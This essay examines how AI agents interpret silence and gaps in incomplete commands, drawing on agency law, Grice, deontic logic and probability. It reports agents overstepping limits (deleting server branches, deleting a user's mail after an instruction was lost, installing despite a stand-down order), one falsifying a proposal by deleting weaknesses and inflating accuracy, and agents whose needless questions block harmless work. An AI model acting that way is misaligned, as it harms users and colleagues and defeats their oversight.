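# Does a principal's silence count as an instruction? Default rules for agents acting on incomplete commands

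## Incomplete commands and the ways to read silence

An incomplete command does not say what to do in some situation its recipient meets. Nearly all commands are incomplete, because nobody foresees every situation or has time to write out an answer for each. Lawyers, economists, philosophers of language and computer scientists have all asked how to interpret the gaps. The recipient might be free to do whatever the command did not forbid, might be limited to what it authorised, or might have to work out what the person who gave it would have said. The problem now arises daily in software, because people direct AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) in a sentence or two.

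Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version-control program, a branch is a movable pointer to a saved snapshot of a project. Developers create one for each piece of work they want to keep apart from the main version. Colleagues fetch one another's branches from a shared server, so deleting a branch there affects all of them. Deleting a branch on one developer's machine doesn't delete it from the server unless the developer separately requests that, as Loeliger explains in *Version Control with Git* (2009).

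The user has not mentioned the server and may have meant only the local branches. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that handled this request by listing the branches on the server, matching their names against a pattern and issuing a command to delete the matches. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible, which is a little too strong. According to *Remote Branches*, a chapter of a Git manual, the server generally keeps the underlying data for a while, so an accidental deletion is often easy to repair if somebody notices it before the server's routine disposal of unused data runs.

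### Principal, agent, scope

Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of American agency law, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that they want another, the agent, to act for them and under their control, and the agent agrees. Computer scientists also call AI systems "agents", so here the user is the principal and the coding program is the agent.

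The Restatement also requires agents to act only within their actual authority, so a great deal depends on an instruction's scope, the set of actions and objects it covers. "Clean up old branches" leaves its scope open. "Clean up" could mean delete, archive or list for review, and "old" could refer to the date of the last change or to work that the team has finished. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, separates ambiguous wording like this from missing requirements, such as the server, which the command doesn't specify.

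A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. The loss of a colleague's branch counts as one only if the request did not cover the server. If the request did cover the server, the agent has done its job, perhaps badly, even though the command and the result are the same.

A default rule settles a matter unless the principal says otherwise. The term comes from contract law, where default rules fill gaps in an agreement and the parties may replace them with their own terms. In the example, a default rule would be "Local branches only, unless the user mentions the server." The security firm Trail of Bits has something close to this rule in *Git Cleanup*, a set of written instructions that users can install in a coding agent. *Git Cleanup* describes its job as cleaning up local branches and local working copies.

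### Four responses to the gap

The agent can treat silence as permission, treat it as prohibition, infer what the user would have said, or ask.

An agent that takes silence as permission deletes the old branches on the server along with the local ones, because nobody put the server off limits. If the user wanted both sets deleted, a four-word command was enough, but if not, a colleague may lose a branch that only looked abandoned. The permissive reading can also leave the decision to whoever designed the software. In a test from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to share some notes with a person the user knew only slightly, and the instruction did not specify how much access to give. The agent used the program's default setting, "Full Access".

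The restrictive reading leaves the server alone because nobody authorised a change to it. This can be a mistake, though usually one that is easy to correct, since the user can still add "and the server too". Deleting finished branches from a server is ordinary housekeeping, and GitHub's *Tidying up after Pull Requests* (2012) announced a button for it. A user who presses that button every week will think the agent did half the work. The restrictive reading is also harder to apply than it looks. The user said "clean up" and never "delete", so a strict enough agent could conclude that it may not delete anything anywhere. Anthropic's automatic checker, which blocks the server deletion, works on the principle that such a request does not authorise a batch delete.

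Both rules fill every gap in advance, regardless of who the user is. An agent can instead try to infer the hypothetical instruction, meaning what the user would have said if asked. It might check whether the team has merged the server branches into the main version, who last worked on them, and whether this user has deleted such branches before. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks with some of the information removed, notes that agents can potentially recover a missing detail by exploring, for example by listing the contents of a folder. But facts about the branches don't establish what the user wants, and a plausible guess can be wrong without looking like a guess. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody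 else. Guessing from the goal alone can take an agent even further from what the user wants. *Just Do It!?* reports that a GPT-5 agent, told to ensure that a proposal was accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, changes that few users would have explicitly requested.

If the user replies, the agent can ask instead of guessing. It may lack a fact ("which branches count as old?") or permission ("may I delete these from the server?"). *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two because an agent can know every fact and still need permission. In the paper's example, which resembles the branch case, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply, but the same request does not clearly permit deleting it permanently.

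Questions use up the user's attention. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval requests, and that over time people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% figure does not show how many had stopped looking closely, since a careful user might also accept most requests. *LHAW* sensibly recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption, but it does not quantify the burden of interrupting. Needless questions can also block harmless actions, as in one case recorded in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should.

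An agent may also do none of these things, because it does not notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents into three kinds: some ask, some state an assumption and go ahead, and some show no sign of noticing that anything is missing. A user can read a stated assumption ("I took this to mean local branches only") in one line and correct it, though after a deletion the correction may come too late. *AgentAbstain* examines five cases in which the instructions depended on verbs such as "finalize", which could mean save or send. The models consistently failed to raise the ambiguity, even where the action might be irreversible. Such an agent appears to follow the permissive rule, but it is not following any rule, and advice about how to treat gaps will do little to help if it doesn't notice them.

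A finished job is poor evidence that the agent interpreted an incomplete command correctly. When Huang and colleagues made the limits on a task vague or withheld them, agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance with the intended limits fell by 73 points. Some of that fall comes from the scoring, which held agents to limits that nobody had told them. Still, the user in the branch example has the same problem, because the list of branches looks short and tidy and doesn't show that the agent deleted too much.

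### Why the user said nothing

Which response serves the user depends on the reason for the silence.

The user may never have thought of the server. Someone looking at a long list of branches on a laptop can easily forget, or may never have known, that separate copies exist elsewhere. Huang and colleagues point out that users may lack the time or domain knowledge to specify everything. This silence doesn't show what the user wants, because the user has not yet formed a wish. An agent that reads it as permission is assuming a decision the user never made. The agent does better to leave the server alone or ask, and its question may need to explain what the server is for.

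The user may also have said nothing because they thought the answer was obvious. The obvious answer depends on the team's habits. The request plainly includes merged branches on the server if the team clears them off every Friday, but not if it keeps the server as an archive. In such cases the agent should infer the answer from those habits, and asking will irritate a user who believes they have already been clear.

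A user who deliberately left the matter to the agent's judgement has in effect given it permission to choose sensibly. That permission covers looking at each branch and deciding whether to delete it, but hardly covers deleting every branch that matches a pattern. An agent that asks about every branch hands the work back to the user who was trying to delegate it.

Sometimes a user knows what they want but finds it too much trouble to spell out. Typing the names of forty branches, for example, takes longer than deleting them. The agent can then infer the list and show it to the user, who can correct it with much less work than writing it. The agent can also infer more from an omission when the missing words would have been easy to add. If a user who knows the risk leaves out "not the server", the agent has some reason to think the user does not mind, but it can infer almost nothing from the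 absence of exceptions that would fill a page.

Finally, the user may have already given the missing instruction. AI agents work from a record of the conversation, and when it grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Willison (2026) reproduces the account of Summer Yue, who asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small trial inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting her mail.

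Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in an experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction, went through one compaction, and then received a message such as "continue" that authorised nothing. It deleted mail in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived. The agent therefore usually held back even after losing the instruction, but far less reliably. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In wider tests, the summarising programs kept 17% of such instructions on average.

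A lost instruction remains in force, so the agent should have read Yue's silence as a prohibition. But it could see nothing that distinguished her silence from that of a user who had never cared, and silence from the other causes looks the same. An agent therefore has to judge which cause is likely and how bad a mistake would be under each. If it knows its record has been compacted, it has a reason to doubt any apparent absence of limits.

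### Silence after the agent has announced a plan

Now suppose the agent replies, "I will delete these eleven branches from the server", and the user says nothing. This silence is different because the agent has raised the matter and the user could object with one word. A user who has read the message can no longer have overlooked the server or found it too tedious to mention. If the silence does not mean consent, the most likely explanation is now that the user has not read the message.

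Contract law has long dealt with a similar problem. UNIDROIT's *Formation and Authority of Agents*, part of an intergovernmental body's principles for commercial contracts, states that silence does not by itself count as acceptance, and that the person making an offer cannot change this by announcing that no reply will mean yes. In one illustration, a wine supplier writes that it will assume renewal unless it hears otherwise by the end of November. The buyer ignores the letter, and no new contract exists. In another, a supplier has regularly filled a customer's orders without confirming them, so its silence on a large New Year order binds it. The United Nations sales convention has the same rule, and the decisions collected under it by UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade law commission, include one in which a Danish court found no acceptance by silence between parties who had never dealt with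 each other. The comparison with agents is imperfect, since the recipient of an unwanted offer owes nobody an answer, while a user who has set an agent to work can expect to hear from it. But the same condition suits agents well, so silence can count as consent where both sides have agreed, or have learned from past dealings, that it will.

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source projects, has such an agreement, called lazy consensus. A contributor posts a plan to a public mailing list, waits, usually for 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects. Makers of coding agents have adopted much shorter waits and disagree about what silence means. Cognition's agent Devin proceeds after thirty seconds by default, though users can require it to wait for approval, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. In Cognition's release announcement *Devin 2.1*, Devin waits when it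 is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead. Google's agent Jules also approves its own plan after a time if the user navigates away, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. The coding program Cursor has treated silence as a refusal. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user complained that the agent had reported a rejection the user never made, and a reply explained that requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds. Under xAI's *Plan mode*, the agent waits until the user approves the plan or quits.

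A thirty-second wait gives people time to object only if they are watching the screen. Apache waits 72 hours, and the people on its lists can know beforehand what their silence will mean. A Devin user who has never opened the settings page has agreed to much less. An agent may also not wait at all. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which the person in charge said "continué", by which they ordinarily meant "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began installing in the same turn, which left no time for anyone to object, even though a stand-down order from a second, supervising agent was still in effect.

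### The kinds of evidence

Theories of language, probability and contracts can show what an omission would reveal if people spoke and bargained in certain ways, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether people do. Legal doctrine records how courts have dealt with disputes between agents and principals over instructions, usually after someone had lost money. Formal models of artificial agents give exact results, which hold only as far as their assumptions do. In controlled tests of AI agents, researchers can change one feature of an instruction and see how behaviour changes, though mostly on invented tasks. Records of deployed systems cover real users and real losses but seldom include a comparison group.

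## What an omission conveys in language and logic

Suppose a manager asks which of three reports are finished and an employee answers, "The first two." The manager will conclude that the third is unfinished, although the employee never mentioned it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He called what a speaker conveys this way, without saying it, a conversational implicature.

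Grice assumed that people in a conversation are normally cooperating, and he set out what this involves in a set of maxims. The course handout *Grice's System* gives the maxim of quantity in two parts: a speaker should be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more informative than that. "All three" would have answered the manager's question more fully and was just as easy to say. A cooperative employee who believed it would have said it, so the manager can infer that this employee does not believe all three reports are finished. If the employee knows how far the work has got, the manager can also infer that the employee believes the third report is unfinished. An employee who has lost track may have no idea whether it is finished.

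So the inference works only if the speaker is informed and cooperative, the matter is relevant to the conversation, and the unsaid alternative was about as easy to say. Grice's best-known example meets all these conditions. A teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and praises his English and attendance but doesn't mention his philosophy. The teacher knows how good the pupil is at philosophy, the letter's purpose is to report it, and one more sentence would have done so. Since the teacher bothered to write, the reader can assume some wish to help, and will conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

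An omission conveys much less when a condition fails. The encyclopedia article *Gricean maxim* describes a dispute over speakers of Malagasy, who may withhold information because having it brings prestige. Harnish answered in 1976 that Grice's maxims apply only where people are cooperating, and that these speakers choose not to cooperate. The conditions can also hold to varying degrees, which the probabilistic form of the inference takes into account.

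### The inference applied to the branches

When the user typed "clean up old branches", the agent could infer that they did not want the server's branches deleted, because they would have mentioned the server if they did. The user is cooperative, since they have every reason to help the agent succeed, and adding "and the server too" takes only four words. But a user who has overlooked the server is not informed, and the server's relevance is also doubtful, because such a user does not consider it part of the conversation.

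The second part of the quantity maxim is that people should not spell out what their hearer already knows, which explains why the user who thought the answer was obvious did not state it.

In linguistics, the symmetry problem arises when a speaker leaves out two opposite alternatives that were equally easy to say. The quantity maxim then gives no reason to reject one and not the other. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete branches without mentioning the server. If leaving out "and the server too" means that the user does not want the server's branches deleted, then leaving out "but not the server", which is also four words, means that the user does not want them kept.

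What both sides expect to happen without further words often breaks the tie. If the user knows that the agent touches only local branches unless told otherwise, a user who wants the server included has to say so, and silence conveys "local only". If the user knows that the agent normally cleans both, silence conveys that the server is included. A default rule can therefore give an omission its meaning, but only if both sides know the rule. If only the software's designer knows it, the user did not choose their words with it in mind.

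### Limits that nobody had in mind

The employee with three reports had the unsaid alternative in mind, but people who give orders often have not considered the limits of those orders at all. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in a note to §70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone says "Show the children a game", the hearer teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that they did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. Surely they need not have, and the protest is fair even if they had never thought of dice.

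The speaker had probably not thought of hopscotch either, and hopscotch would have been fine. Which games the order excludes therefore depends on its purpose, and on a view about children and gambling that the speaker could expect other adults to share, rather than on which games the speaker had in mind. Similarly, a user can exclude the server without having thought of it, but the exclusion has to follow from the purpose of the request about as clearly as it does with the dice. A wish for a tidier list of branches doesn't determine what should happen to copies that colleagues use.

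Francis Lieber, a German-American jurist, chose a duller errand. In Lieber's *Hermeneutics*, a treatise on interpretation first published in 1839, a housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counts eight things she has not said:

- The servant should go soon.
- The money is for the meat and is not a present.
- He should buy the kind of meat this household uses for soup.
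- It should be the best he can get at a fair price.
- He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall.
- He should bring back the change.
- He should add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat.
- The meat is for the family and not for him.

Neither simple default would produce this list. A servant who took silence as permission could keep the change, since nobody had forbidden it, while taking silence as prohibition would rule out spending the money, since nobody had said what it was for. The servant gets the errand right by knowing how the household runs and acting in good faith. A new servant would have to ask which butcher the family uses.

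Lieber's main point is that the housekeeper could not have solved the problem by saying more. Each of the eight specifications would have needed others, such as what a fair price should be compared with. He recalls nursery tales about a pedant so anxious to be exact that he never manages to ask for food and starves. An editor's note in a later edition adds a real case. After a boiler explosion on a Thames steamboat killed a fireman in 1838, a coroner's jury described the accident down to the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of hot cinders. The court still found the account defective because it did not fix the time of the explosion or of the death. The jury had written that the man "instantly died", and the court thought this could mean the next day.

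Lieber's example also shows that the effort of speaking should be measured by everything the speaker would have had to say, not just the point later in doubt. The housekeeper could have stated any one of her eight points in a few seconds, but she had no reason to pick out that one, and stating everything of the same kind would have taken longer than the errand. Similarly, "and the server too" is only four words, but the user would have to know already that the server was in doubt.

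### Lists

An omission usually conveys more once a speaker has started a list. Lawyers have a maxim for this, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that to mention one thing is to exclude others. If the user types "delete fix-login, old-menu and test-2", the agent should leave a fourth branch alone. The user was already naming branches and could easily have added another, so the conditions for Grice's inference are likely to hold.

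The maxim can support either default, depending on what the list contains. A list of branches to delete suggests that the rest should stay, while "Clean up the branches, but keep main and release" suggests that the rest may go.

The standard objection is that lists are often only examples. The user may have named "main" and "release" as examples of important branches, and would not want to lose a third called "production". Wittgenstein remarks that people explain what a game is by describing some games, adding "this and similar things", and expecting the hearer to go on from the examples in a particular way. The US Supreme Court took the objection seriously in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), where it said it would treat a statutory list as exclusive only if it was fair to suppose that Congress had considered the missing item and meant to reject it.

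The dice example is consistent with that test, even though the speaker excluded the dice without considering them, because the purpose of the order ruled them out. A list by itself is weaker evidence, and its omissions mean little unless its author was trying to be complete. A phrase such as "for example" shows that the author was not. Without such a phrase, an agent can compare the list with what it could have contained. Someone who names four of the five branches on the screen has probably left the fifth out on purpose, while someone who names four out of three hundred may have been giving examples of a type.

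### Weak and strong permission

Philosophers of law have studied the same omissions with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Georg Henrik von Wright, one of its founders, asks in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), whether a permission is anything more than the absence of a prohibition. He had once thought it was not, but he changed his mind, partly because nobody can list all possible acts. New acts become possible as skills and institutions change, so there will always be some whose status an authority has never considered. His example is that nobody could get drunk before the discovery of distilling, which is wrong because beer is older, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

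Von Wright distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority's rules also cover it, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. The authority need not have thought of the particular act, because a permission can follow logically from other rules. For example, a user who says "you may delete anything on the server" has strongly permitted the deletion of a branch they have forgotten. If the user had said nothing about the server, deleting the branch would be only weakly permitted.

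In *El silencio del derecho* (2002), "The silence of the law", the Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin distinguishes weak permission from explicit permission by imagining that a prohibition is added to an existing set of rules. The prohibition creates a conflict if a rule had allowed the act, but not if the act was only weakly permitted, meaning that no rule prohibited it. Similarly, when a user who has never mentioned the server adds "leave the server alone", the agent has a new instruction that contradicts nothing. But if the user had earlier said "you may delete the server branches too", the agent has to decide whether the later message cancels the earlier one.

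Strong permissions also differ in what the authority commits to. Von Wright describes a minimal form, toleration, in which the authority undertakes only not to interfere. A permission becomes a right when the authority also forbids others to interfere, and a claim when it orders others to help. A user's consent to deleting a branch may therefore be a valid permission without obliging the server's administrator to allow it.

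### Can logic close the gap?

A closure rule settles every matter the other rules leave open. The most familiar one is "whatever is not forbidden is permitted". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz considered it true by virtue of its meaning, and concluded that the law has no gaps where it is silent. If he was right, an agent that found no prohibition would need no further argument for going ahead.

Bulygin and his colleague Carlos Alchourrón had criticised such arguments in *Normative Systems* (1971), and Bulygin later applied the criticism to Raz. The criticism depends on the two meanings of "permitted". If the word means weakly permitted, or "not forbidden", the rule becomes "what is not forbidden is not forbidden", which is a tautology. If it means strongly permitted, the rule becomes "for every act that is not forbidden, some rule permits it", which is a substantive claim and need not be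 true. For example, the user who asked only for old branches to be deleted did not forbid emailing the whole company, but gave no instruction that permits it either.

The permissive rule can still become true in the strong sense if someone with authority issues it. A user could write, "Do whatever you like unless I have told you not to." Von Wright treats such a rule as permission to do everything not already forbidden. The agent's authority then comes from the user's sentence, and an agent that has not received that sentence cannot derive the authority from logic.

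Raz could reply that a court has to decide the cases brought before it, so when someone claims a service and no law grants it, the court should find for the other side. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that if judges have a duty to protect whatever the law leaves unregulated, the duty must come from some legal source and not from the meaning of "permitted". *Mind the (Legal) Gap* discusses the work of Ruiz Manero and Bayón, who place the law's completeness in the rules that tell judges how to decide. Similarly, an instruction such as "if in doubt, ask" can always give an agent a next step without settling whether the act is permitted.

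The opposite closure rule is "whatever is not permitted is forbidden". Suppose the user's only instructions are "Delete old local branches. Leave main alone." The two rules complete these instructions as follows.

| Act | The user's instruction | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old local branch | Do it | Permitted | Permitted |
| Delete main | Don't do it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
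| Delete an old branch on the server | None | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Email the author of an old branch | None | Permitted | Forbidden |

Both columns are consistent with everything the user said and leave no act undecided. The legal scholar Guarinoni quotes Alchourrón and Bulygin's two requirements for a closure rule, that it make the system complete and that it introduce no new inconsistencies. Both defaults can meet these requirements, so logic gives no reason to prefer either. The user might also want neither column, since they could welcome the email but hate the deletion.

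The restrictive rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, needs careful wording to be consistent. If a user has expressly permitted neither deleting a server branch nor leaving it in place, the rule forbids both, but the agent cannot avoid doing one of them. Von Wright noticed this and suggested limiting the rule to positive acts, so that an agent without permission to do something may always refrain. The permissive rule doesn't have this problem, because permission to delete and permission not to delete are compatible.

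Von Wright's repair works well for branches, which stay where they are if the agent does nothing, but less well when something will change unless the agent acts. If a program is scheduled to wipe a folder at midnight, the repaired rule forbids the agent to stop it without authority but allows the agent to let it run.

Closure rules also hide differences that matter for interpretation. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro, 2018) separates conduct that no lawmaker intends to regulate, such as moving a little finger, from conduct that lawmakers deliberately leave to individuals. The permissive rule counts both as permitted. Applied to an agent, the rule would treat a user who overlooked the server the same as a user who chose to leave it to the agent's judgement.

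### Databases and access lists

A program needs some response when it finds no entry, so computer scientists have had to choose explicit rules for that case. Raymond Reiter named one of them, the closed-world assumption, in 1978. Under it, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it from the database. For example, an airline timetable that shows no Tuesday flight from Leeds to Lisbon is good evidence that the airline has none. Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown. This is the safer way to read a medical record that doesn't mention a penicillin allergy. The closed-world assumption suits databases that someone has committed to keeping complete, much as Grice's inference depends on an informed speaker.

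Applied to commands, the assumption can produce either default. A missing entry means the agent may not act if the database lists permissions, but may go ahead if it lists prohibitions. Summer Yue's inbox agent, whose record had lost her instruction to wait, was in effect relying on a list of prohibitions with an entry missing.

Reiter also found that the assumption can contradict the database itself. From "Ann or Bob is on duty", a program can't derive that Ann is on duty, and it can't derive that Bob is, so it concludes that neither is. Commands of the same form cause a related problem. An agent told to keep at least one of two backups finds no rule against deleting the first and none against deleting the second. If it applies the permissive default to each separately, it might delete both.

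In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for the restrictive default in computer security, under which a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. They called this the principle of fail-safe defaults and reasoned that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant access to someone who needs it, that person will complain and the designer can fix the error. Under a permissive default, the designer may forget to shut someone out, and the mistake may go unnoticed because the system keeps working normally.

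This is an argument from consequences, which is what the choice between defaults needs. It applies fairly well to the branches, since the user is likely to notice an untouched server sooner than a colleague notices a missing branch. The argument is weaker where a refusal does harm before anyone can correct it. For example, a fire door that stays locked when the power fails keeps intruders out, but it also traps the people inside.

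### What a request takes for granted

People also leave assumptions unstated because their wording already carries them. Someone who says "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that there is one such reservation, an assumption that linguists call a presupposition. In "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), David Lewis observed that when a presupposition is new to hearers, they usually add it to what everyone is assuming and carry on. He called this accommodation. For example, someone who hears "I have to pick up my sister" usually accepts that the speaker has a sister without asking for proof.

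Lewis held that the hearer supplies what is missing "provided that nobody objects". *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this condition, bases tests of AI agents on the idea, and notes that for an agent the objection can come from a search result. If the search finds two reservations under the name Sophia Silva, the presupposition that there is only one is false. The agent cannot repair it by choosing one, because a hearer cannot supply what is missing when it is unclear which of several candidates the speaker means.

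Lewis applied accommodation to permission as well. When someone with the authority to permit an act says that it is permissible, the boundary of what is permissible moves to make the statement true. In a companion paper, "A Problem about Permission", he asked how far it moves. In his example, a master who has ordered a slave to carry rocks every day gives him Friday off. The slave presumably must still carry rocks on Saturday, though the master has not said so. Lewis found no simple rule that draws the line in the right place, so even a strong permission leaves something to interpretation.

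An agent can reasonably take a request to presuppose permission for the steps it cannot do without. A user who writes "delete the server copies once you have archived them" has not said "you may archive them", but the request makes no sense otherwise. "Clean up old branches" presupposes that old branches exist and that the agent may list them. It does not presuppose permission to delete anything on the server, because the request would also make sense from someone who wanted only the local branches deleted.

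Lewis's condition also assumes that somebody can object, but nobody can if the agent treats the server as included without saying so.

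## When silence is evidence: probability, stakes and the cost of asking

When the conditions for Grice's inference are only partly met, an agent can still use probability theory to estimate how likely a silent user is to object.

Suppose a thousand users type "clean up old branches", and 300 of them would object to deletions on the server while 700 would approve. If nine in ten objectors add "but not the server" and nobody who approves says so, 30 objectors and 700 approvers stay silent. The chance that a user objects therefore falls from 30% to about 4% if that user is silent.

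If only one in ten objectors speaks up, 270 of the 970 silent users object, or 28%. The agent has learned almost nothing.

Silence can even be evidence against acting. Suppose these users are accustomed to a tool that touches only local branches, so 60% of those who want the server included say so, while still only one in ten objectors speaks up. The silent users are now 270 objectors and 280 approvers, so the chance that a silent user objects has risen to 49%.

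To put this generally, let p be the chance that the user objects, before the agent takes the silence into account. Let f be the chance that a user who objects would have said so, and g the chance that a user who approves would have said "go ahead". Then:

Chance of objection given silence = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The top line is the share of all users who object and stay silent, and the bottom line is the share who stay silent for either reason. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to see what the silence contributes if the result is written as odds, meaning the chance of an objection divided by the chance of approval:

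Odds of objection given silence = p / (1 − p) × (1 − f) / (1 − g)

Silence affects the result only through the second fraction, which is below 1 when f is greater than g. So silence is evidence of permission only if a principal who objects is more likely to speak up than one who approves. If both are equally likely to speak up, silence makes no difference.

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses the same kind of ratio to judge whether an argument from missing evidence is good. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would have seen it whether or not it was there, so the lack of sightings has no bearing on whether it exists. But when someone accuses their partner of an affair and the partner says nothing, the silence is evidence that the accusation is true, because a person with some reluctance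 to lie is more likely to deny a false accusation than a true one.

Young and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. Their 325 participants read about a politician who ignored a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign of bad news, and gave it more weight when it came from the finance minister than from a junior politician outside the finance department, who might not have known the answer.

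The value of p has to come from evidence other than the silence. A developer who estimates it from complaints by past users who had not mentioned the server would count silence twice, because that estimate already reflects their silence and the formula would adjust for it again.

### Why limits go unsaid

The chance f is the chance that a user who would object thinks of the matter, multiplied by the chance that such a user, having thought of it, finds it worth the trouble to object. If half the objectors think of the server and 80% of those mention it, f is 0.4.

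A user who has thought of a limit will probably type it if the harm they expect it to prevent is greater than the effort of typing. That expected harm is the damage multiplied by the chance that the agent would otherwise cause it. Suppose effort and harm are measured on the same scale, and typing a limit takes 0.1 units of effort. If there is a 50% chance that the agent will choose a date format the user dislikes, and the annoyance would be 0.1, a warning is worth 0.05. If an email to the whole company would do the user 50 units of harm, but they put the chance of it at one in a thousand, that warning is also worth 0.05. The user therefore types neither. They may also leave a limit unsaid because they have never thought of it.

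Trivial, obvious and unforeseen limits therefore all go unsaid, though the obvious ones can be very serious. For the company email, f is close to zero because nobody expects to have to forbid it, so silence barely changes p, which stays close to 1. An agent that reasons "they never told me not to" wrongly assumes that the principal would have voiced any objection.

The same causes keep g low. A user who has never thought of the server won't mention it, either to protect it or to include it. Lieber's housekeeper did not tell her servant that he could spend the money, because that was obvious too.

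Users also think mainly about how an action will affect them. If a deletion would hurt a colleague more than the user, the user has less reason to type a warning, so silence is weaker evidence that the deletion won't harm other people.

### Arguments from silence

Historians argue from silence when they conclude that something did not happen because a writer who should have mentioned it didn't. The philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a test for such arguments, which Milstead describes in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. McGrew asks how likely the writer was to notice the event, how likely they were to record it if they noticed, and how likely that record was to survive and become known to historians. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of f, here the chance that a mention would have reached us if the event had happened. If each probability is 90%, f is about 73%, and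 the absence of a mention lowers an even chance that the event happened to 21%. If each is 67%, the chance falls only to 41%, so an argument from silence can be weak even when each step is fairly likely.

AI agents need the third step too, because compaction can remove a user's instruction. Wang and colleagues measured an average survival rate of 17%. If nine in ten objectors mention the server but only 17% of their warnings survive, the effective value of f falls from 0.9 to about 0.15, and the chance that an apparently silent user objects rises from 4% to 27%.

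Silence is even weaker evidence when information has to pass through a longer chain. Milstead's main example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the gospels of Luke and John because the later historian Eusebius does not report Papias mentioning them. For such a mention to reach us through Eusebius, both writers had to notice the relevant information, record it and have the record survive, which makes six steps. If each step has a 60% chance, the silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the gospels from 50% to about 51%. An agent that receives its task from another agent is in a similar position, since the user had to mention the server and the first agent had to pass that information on.

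The philosopher John Lange doubted that historians could find the probabilities such arguments need, because an event may be the only one of its kind. Milstead responds by trying a range of reasonable values and checking whether the conclusion holds. Developers of AI agents can estimate these probabilities more easily than historians, since thousands of users give similar commands and a developer could ask a sample of silent users what they had wanted. Without such checks, people can easily overrate silence as evidence. *The silence of Thucydides* argues that scholars have done this with the Greek historian, whose failure to mention civil conflict in a city is far weaker evidence than they commonly assume.

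Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, has studied the everyday version, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." In a column for the Illinois Times, he describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, because he would have heard. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists the five conditions that Goldberg thinks make such reasoning reliable enough for knowledge:

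- Some source is disposed to report on the subject.
- The source reliably uncovers and publishes the facts.
- It has had enough time to do so.
- The person would have come across any report.
- The person has come across none.

Most of these conditions also apply to a user and an agent, with the user as the source. A user who knows about the server and has had time to read the agent's plan may meet them all. The condition about time may not be met if the agent proceeds after thirty seconds, and the condition about coming across the report may not be met if the conversation has been compacted.

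*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* also describes how the reasoning can fail without anyone noticing. A white factory worker in 1980s Detroit hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects this because he thinks he would have read about it in the newspaper if it were true. But the same racial injustice that leads to the stops also keeps them out of the news. A coding agent faces a similar problem with beginners, who are the least likely to know that the server holds separate copies, and so the least likely to mention it. A value of f averaged over all users will be too high for them.

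According to *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024), Goldberg also argues more generally that speakers may assume by default that a silent listener has not rejected what they said, because a cooperative listener would have voiced any disagreement. He allows exceptions, such as when the matter is trivial, the listener stands to lose by objecting, or responding is hard. The claim is about assertions, but it would also support an agent that announces a plan, hears nothing back and assumes the principal has not rejected it.

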